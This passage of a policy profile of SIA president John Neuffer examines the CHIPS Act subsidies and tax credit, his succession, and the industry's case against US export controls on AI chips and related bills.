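The cost per job was also high. By SIA's own forecast, $50 billion would create 70,000 jobs, at about $714,000 each. Supporters answered that the money was meant to secure the supply of chips, and that chip factories support many more jobs among suppliers and builders. The supply argument is stronger, but SIA had promoted the job numbers itself, so it was fair for critics to calculate the cost per job.

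William Lazonick and Matt Hopkins raised the most awkward objection in *Why the CHIPS Are Down* (2021). They calculated that five large SIA members (Intel, IBM, Qualcomm, Texas Instruments and Broadcom) had spent $249 billion buying back their own shares between 2011 and 2020, almost five times what SIA wanted from taxpayers. They argued that the companies could have spent this money on factories instead of returning it to investors. Congress responded by forbidding companies to use grants for buybacks, and the Commerce Department gave preference to applicants that promised to limit them for five years. These rules are weaker than they sound because a company that receives a grant for a factory it had already planned to build can use its own money for other purposes. The tax credit had no buyback condition.

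A defender could fairly call Qualcomm's buybacks irrelevant, since the company does not build factories and received little from the law. That argument does not apply to Intel, which won the largest grant.

### A larger credit, and what companies had built by late 2026

In March 2025 President Donald Trump called the CHIPS Act "horrible" and asked Congress to scrap it. Four months later, he signed a tax law that raised the credit from 25% to 35% for factories that enter service from 2026. A company that spends $20 billion on a qualifying plant can now claim $7 billion instead of $5 billion, and receives the money even if it owes no tax. In August the government also took a stake of about 10% in Intel, largely in exchange for grants the company had not yet received. That partly addressed Sanders's complaint, because taxpayers would share in any profits.

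A company must begin construction by 31 December 2026 to qualify for the credit. *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill to Urge Congress* (Read, July 2026) reported that executives were asking for an extension of several years. SEMI, the separate association for the wider supply chain, organised the visit and argued that companies need years to find a site, get permits, and arrange finance. It also wanted the credit to cover materials and design. Fabless companies, which had failed to get design covered in 2022, were therefore still asking for it.

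The argument that the industry needs help is weaker now. Worldwide chip sales were $159.7 billion in August 2026, up 144.3% from a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *Global chip sales top $1 trillion in first eight months of 2026* (2026). Costs still differ between countries, but high sales make it more likely that companies would build some of these factories without help.

When it announced Neuffer's retirement, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2026) credited the incentives with more than $600 billion of private investment and said US capacity was on course to more than triple by 2032. Much of that investment is announced plans, which companies can delay or cancel. If half of the $600 billion qualified at 35%, the credit would cost $105 billion, more than four times the original estimate.

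The claim about capacity matches a forecast that SIA and the Boston Consulting Group published in 2024. They expected American capacity to triple between 2022 and 2032, but the country's share of the world total to rise only from 10% to 14%, because other countries were building too. Without the law, they thought the share would have fallen to 8%. Even on SIA's own forecast, the American share would remain far below the 37% of 1990, the figure with which the campaign began. They expected a much larger gain in advanced logic chips, with the American share rising from nothing to 28%.

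Some of this has happened. TSMC began volume production in Arizona in late 2024, and Intel opened an advanced factory there in 2025. But Intel has delayed its first Ohio factory until 2030 or later, and Wolfspeed, whose chief executive sat on SIA's board, went through bankruptcy in 2025. Much of the spending is still to come. SEMI expects US factories that use 300-millimetre wafers, the standard size for advanced chips, to increase equipment spending from $18.1 billion in 2026 to $40.6 billion in 2029, according to 이 (2026), in *미국, 반도체 제조 강국 복귀 가속…12인치 장비 지출 2배 이상으로 늘린다*. The law has helped bring advanced manufacturing back to the United States. Whether it was worth the money depends mainly on how likely one thinks a disruption in Taiwan is.

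### Research and the world council

The SIA presidency came with a seat on the board of the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a consortium the industry set up in 1982. It pools money from companies and government agencies, pays for university research that no single company would fund alone, and gives its members early access to the results and the students. In January 2025 the Commerce Department awarded $285 million of CHIPS Act money to one of the consortium's subsidiaries for an institute that develops computer models of chip production. Neuffer was a director of an organisation that gained from a law he had lobbied for, although SIA had always openly asked for research money.

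He also took part in the World Semiconductor Council, which grew out of a 1996 agreement between the United States and Japan after a decade of disputes over chips. The council brings together industry executives from China, Taiwan, Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States once a year, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductor Leaders Agree on Global Policy Agenda* (2018). The executives agree on recommendations on matters such as tariffs, counterfeits and environmental rules, which officials from the same places then meet to consider. The recommendations are not binding, but as with APEC, they are useful because they give governments a position that rival industries have already accepted.

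The council's work on subsidies is somewhat at odds with SIA's support for the CHIPS Act. In 2017 the participating governments endorsed guidelines that public support for chip companies should be transparent and should not distort markets. SIA's own tax return describes its global work as support for "non-discriminatory and market-based trade policies". Three years after the guidelines were endorsed, SIA was asking Congress for tens of billions of dollars. It argued that the United States had to compete because other governments were already subsidizing their chip industries. Every other country could use the same argument, which can lead to a subsidy race.

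### Retirement and succession

SIA announced on 28 January 2026 that Neuffer would retire around the middle of the year, once it had appointed a successor. It hired the recruiters Korn Ferry to find one. The announcement listed the chip incentives and several trade successes, including a global deal against tariffs on data sent across borders. WTO members had first made that commitment in 1998 and repeatedly renewed it, so SIA can only have helped to extend it.

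The search took a little longer than planned. SIA chose Michael Robbins to start on 1 October, and Neuffer agreed to stay through September, according to I-Connect007. Robbins headed the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, which represents makers of drones and other robotic vehicles. He had earlier lobbied for airline pilots and spent ten years working for Representative John Dingell of Michigan, finishing as his chief of staff. He was also an officer in the Navy Reserve.

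Like Neuffer, Robbins came from outside the chip industry, but his expertise was in Congress and defence rather than trade negotiations and Asia. The directors did not describe this as a change of direction, but it fit how the job had changed since 2014. SIA's most valuable benefit now came from Congress, and national security had become central to chip policy.

Robbins took over, and by 7 October he was commenting on the monthly sales figures as president. In November the board chose John Forsyth of Cirrus Logic to succeed Lisa Su of AMD as chair, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *John Forsyth, Cirrus Logic President and CEO, Elected Chair of Semiconductor Industry* (2026). No new job for Neuffer had become public by early December. An index of tax filings lists a John Neuffer as an unpaid director of USITO, the Beijing office he once chaired, as recently as 2025. However,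 the index matches people by name alone and does not show whether he kept the seat after leaving SIA.

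## His public case on export controls for AI chips

While SIA was asking Congress for subsidies, it was also trying to keep China, its members' largest foreign market, open. The US government had begun to limit what American companies could sell there, first restricting sales to particular customers such as the telecoms group Huawei and then, from 2022, sales of AI chips generally. Neuffer accepted that some sales should be illegal, but he objected to how many were banned and to who made that decision.

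### The argument

The fullest early version of Neuffer's case is the *Written Testimony from the Semiconductor Industry Association*, which went to a House subcommittee in September 2018. His biography appears at the end, but the text is in the association's name.

SIA's first argument was that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps American chip companies ahead. American companies spent 18.7% of their revenue on research and development in 2017, nearly $36 billion. China bought about a third of the world's chips that year, and American companies made a little over half of those sales, worth $66.4 billion. At the average rate, sales in China paid for about $12 billion of research. A chip goes out of date within a few years, so its maker must pay to develop the next one. If Washington forbids a sale that other governments allow, the Chinese customer can buy from a rival in South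 Korea, Japan or Europe, which then gets the money for research instead.

SIA concluded that export controls should be based only on national security and foreign policy. It wanted regular reviews of the controls so that they did not restrict ordinary commercial chips, and it wanted all the major chip-producing countries to adopt the same controls.

Neuffer's central claim was that sales of "non-sensitive, commercial products to China" drove American research. He made it in a 2020 SIA statement, after the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Huawei. He also said that the administration's sudden move away from a narrower approach surprised him.

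The word "non-sensitive" matters a great deal in that sentence. Most of the $66.4 billion came from ordinary chips for phones, computers and appliances, for which the argument is strong. It is weaker for AI chips, because in 2022 no company outside the United States and China sold a good substitute for Nvidia's, so a Chinese buyer whom Nvidia turned away could not simply switch to a South Korean or Japanese supplier. The point about foreign rivals applies much better to chipmaking machines, where Dutch and Japanese companies compete with American ones.

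### From the first AI chip rules to the diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. On 7 October 2022 it restricted sales to China of chipmaking equipment, certain advanced computing chips and anything for supercomputers. SIA told its members that BIS had also tightened the rules for some companies already on its blacklist, the Entity List. SIA's public response was mild. In a statement without Neuffer's name on it, SIA (2022) said it understood the security goal and asked the government to apply the rules "in a targeted way" and together with other countries.

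Nvidia then designed slower chips for China that were just within the limits, and by the following summer the government was preparing to restrict those too. Chip company chiefs travelled to Washington to object. Fortune (2023) reported that equipment makers such as Applied Materials had suffered most so far, cutting billions of dollars from their sales projections. Neuffer had told Bloomberg in May that China was the largest market for American chips, according to TechNode (2023).

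On 17 July SIA (2023) asked the administration to refrain from further restrictions until it had consulted industry and experts on whether the existing ones were narrow, clear, consistent and "fully coordinated with allies". This statement too did not quote Neuffer. SIA complained that the rules were "at times unilateral", and the qualifier "at times" was fair, because Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to restrict some chipmaking machines. It also warned of retaliation, and two months earlier China had barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips. But SIA described China as the largest market for "commodity semiconductors", while the new rules were about AI chips, which are not commodities.

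Republicans in Congress were unimpressed. Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired a House committee on competition with China, said he was alarmed that some chief executives still wanted weaker controls. Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told the White House in *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls* (2023) to put national security ahead of commercial interests. BIS went ahead and tightened the limits on 17 October 2023. SIA replied the same day, again without naming Neuffer, that overly broad controls by one country could hurt American companies without making anyone safer.

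The largest fight came in January 2025, when the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion" rule a week before leaving office. The rule extended controls to nearly the whole world and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), covered the weights of AI models as well as chips. BIS sorted countries into three groups: eighteen close partners could buy fairly freely, China and others under American arms embargoes stayed under the existing restrictions, and every other country got a quota.

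The quota was 790 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Each country could therefore buy the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s in total, a much tighter limit for India than for Luxembourg.

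Neuffer responded on 13 January in a statement from SIA (2025). He said he was "deeply disappointed" that the administration was rushing out such a large change without meaningful input from industry, and warned that the rule could hand important markets to competitors.

In April, SIA set out its detailed objections in *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association On The Interim Final Rule* (2025). It warned that a single cloud company could use up a country's quota and leave nothing for its rivals, and that companies would apply early and ask for too much. It also objected that NATO allies such as Poland had quotas, and that unfinished chips counted again each time they moved between plants in different countries, so a country with packaging factories could exhaust its allowance on chips that were only passing through. SIA asked for rules simple enough for companies to follow, and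 for a verifiable check on whether foreign suppliers already offered enough comparable chips to make a control pointless.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It promised a replacement, but none had come a year later, according to David Feith's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). Feith, a former Trump administration official who favours strict controls, thought there were some good reasons for dropping the rule. But the Biden administration had folded older limits on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into it, and those limits seem to have lapsed too. For months, he said, subsidiaries in places like Malaysia could apparently buy Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, until BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026. SIA had asked for a simpler rule,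 but its members faced a confusing gap in the controls.

### Nvidia's China sales and the bills in Congress

According to Feith, the Trump administration blocked Nvidia's sales of the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in December approved sales to China of the much stronger H200. A speaker at a briefing by the think tank CFR said China did not plan to make a chip as good as the H200 for another two years.

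Many in Congress wanted firmer limits, and Neuffer's last interventions opposed their bills. In a letter to congressional leaders on 5 September 2025, he attacked the GAIN AI Act, which would have required companies that needed a licence to export advanced chips to certify that no American customer wanted them. Neuffer argued that nobody could honestly certify this, because any American buyer could halt an export indefinitely by expressing interest. Chip companies make many products to order, so even a normal production time might look like a backlog. The bill also covered chips for gaming consoles and added licence requirements for more than 140 countries.

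These are good objections, and they follow from SIA's 2018 position, because the bill gave domestic buyers priority whether or not an export was dangerous. His prediction that it would "irreparably harm" world demand for American chips is much harder to believe, since buyers were competing for every AI chip Nvidia could supply. Congress left the provision out of that year's defence act.

The Chip Security Act would require makers of advanced AI chips to build in ways of checking where each chip is, so that the authorities can detect smuggling. For example, a server at a known location could send the chip a coded message and measure how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) supported the bill on the grounds that China had repeatedly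 smuggled chips to train its AI models.

In an early March 2026 statement (SIA, 2026), Neuffer said SIA's members opposed smuggling but could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He added that the mandates would be costly and could make foreign customers distrust American chips.

His doubt about feasibility looks weaker now. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed a November MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, who said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, he has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Still, in December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. If Foster is right, an SIA member with a seat on the board privately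 thought the task possible while SIA was publicly calling it potentially infeasible. Neuffer's better objection, his worry about foreign customers' trust, would remain.

Two other bills went forward alongside it. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review licences for sensitive chips before they took effect, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict their sales of chipmaking equipment to China. ITI, where Neuffer had worked before SIA, wrote to the armed services committees in early September 2026 asking them to remove all three from the annual defence bill. Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that the AI company Anthropic supported the bills and left ITI over the letter. By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions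 in the House and Senate*. A month later senators were still considering whether to include the three bills.

All the SIA statements above date from Neuffer's presidency. As of early December, SIA does not appear to have taken a new position on the controls under Robbins. Coverage of the Foster interview quoted SIA's March position.

### The 2020 forecast and what happened

To show that losing China would cost the United States its lead, SIA used a study from March 2020, BCG's *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (2020). The consultants examined companies that accounted for more than 90% of US chip sales and estimated how much revenue from Chinese customers they would lose in two scenarios. They expected the losses to force cuts in research, which would cost the companies further business. BCG gave these results for the following three to five years:

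| Scenario | Loss of world market share | Loss of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The restrictions of early 2020 stay in place | 8 percentage points | 16% |
| A complete ban on sales to Chinese customers | 18 percentage points | 37% |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, citing the study, put the cost of a complete ban at $83 billion a year and 124,000 jobs.

American companies then had about 48% of the world market, so losing 18 points of share would cut their revenue by about 37% if the market stayed the same size. The two columns are therefore nearly the same forecast. Share is the fairer test because revenue can rise in a growing market even as share falls. By the consultants' figures, share should have fallen to about 40% with no new restrictions and to about 30% with a ban.

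It did neither, and American companies still had about half the market in 2024. World sales were $412 billion in 2017 and $791.7 billion in 2025, according to SIA's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025*. A forecast that SIA endorsed in mid-2026 put that year's total at $1.5 trillion. These totals don't show the American share, but half of the 2025 figure would be nearly $400 billion, about double what American companies sold in 2017.

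The forecast did badly, though not as badly as it seems, because the government never imposed the complete ban. It went well beyond the 2020 restrictions, but most ordinary chips remained legal to sell, and total chip sales in China rose 17.3% in 2025.

The larger problem is that the model did not include the AI boom. Nvidia's annual revenue grew from about $11 billion in its 2020 financial year to about $130 billion in 2025, a gain larger than the loss predicted for the whole industry. While demand exceeded supply, Nvidia could sell other customers the chips it could not send to China. The same controls would have cost it more in an ordinary market, and nobody can know how much American companies would have earned with both the boom and free access to China. The downward spiral that SIA feared has not happened so far, because the boom left the leading companies with plenty of money for research.

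Companies that weren't benefiting from the AI boom had less protection. A April 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, cited in an Asia Society article, found that the controls imposed "significant costs" on the American firms whose technology they were meant to protect. This study supports Neuffer's case better than the 2020 forecast does. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), a later model from ITIF, an industry-friendly think tank, adds less evidence than it seems to, because it reuses data from the consultants and SIA and assumes that controls will spread until American companies lose all their revenue from China.

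### The case for controls, and the industry's reply

Supporters of the controls mostly do not dispute that American companies lose some sales because of them. They think computing power decides who leads in AI, and that leading is worth more than the lost sales. Feith told the Senate committee that China has excellent engineers, abundant energy and a government ready to spend, which leaves chips as its main weakness. A country with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. He thought the advantages of leading included precise targeting in war, surveillance of individuals on a scale no earlier dictatorship could manage, and cyberattack capabilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos model.

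On supply, he cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 the United States would produce AI chips equivalent to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300s and Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, about 1% to 2% as much. He said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly complained of shortages. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it wrote the 2022 rules, made a more modest claim. He told The Wire China that he had never expected a huge gap in AI itself and had aimed to keep it as big as he could.

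Feith cited an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's computing power. A B300 does somewhat more than twice the work of an H100, so the median is well above Huawei's likely output for 2026. Feith concluded that enforcement needed the Chip Security Act. One could also conclude that the controls had been keeping out far fewer chips than intended.

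The two sides disagree most about whether controls push China to build its own chips. Feith argued that China would do so anyway. It came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls, and he thought selling it AI chips would only help it. SIA's own testimony supports his account of the history. In 2018, four years before the first AI chip rules, SIA reported that China wanted domestic companies to supply at least 70% of its chip market by 2025, up from under 20%, and had earmarked $90 billion to $100 billion for that goal. Neuffer had already spent years at ITI opposing an earlier version of this ambition.

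The industry can reply that Chinese chipmakers need customers as well as an ambitious government. Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia when they could get it, and each new restriction sent more of them to Huawei, whose products improve with the revenue and experience. In its comments on the diffusion rule, SIA added that Huawei and Alibaba were expanding abroad and would welcome business from any country that found American rules too burdensome. Independent analysts share part of this worry. Wessner (2026) concluded in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and recommended targeted restrictions and sustained investment in American innovation.

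Both replies depend on China still wanting to buy American chips. It had received no H200s by April 2026, four months after Washington approved their sale, and Feith suspected that some officials in Beijing were holding the chips back to make Chinese labs use Huawei's. If so, relaxing the controls would bring back less revenue than SIA hoped.

On AI chips, supporters of the controls have had the stronger argument so far. Huawei makes few AI chips, and American companies have prospered without China. Neuffer's case is stronger for chipmaking equipment. Feith nearly agrees with him there, since he too complained that Dutch and Japanese suppliers were still selling to China and undercutting American ones. But SIA wanted Washington to hold back until allies agreed to cooperate, while Feith wanted it to press them and, if necessary, use its legal powers over foreign products that contain American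 technology.

### AI risk

Neuffer's statements on the controls are about trade, competitiveness and, in general terms, national security. He does not discuss in any of them whether advanced AI might be dangerous in itself, for instance because people could lose control of it or use it to make weapons.

SIA came closest to addressing the risks of frontier AI in its comments of April 2025. BIS had written that the diffusion rule would address "only the starkest risks" at the frontier of AI. SIA called this "simply incorrect" because the rule also caught chips for gaming, education and farming, but it did not say which frontier risks it took seriously.
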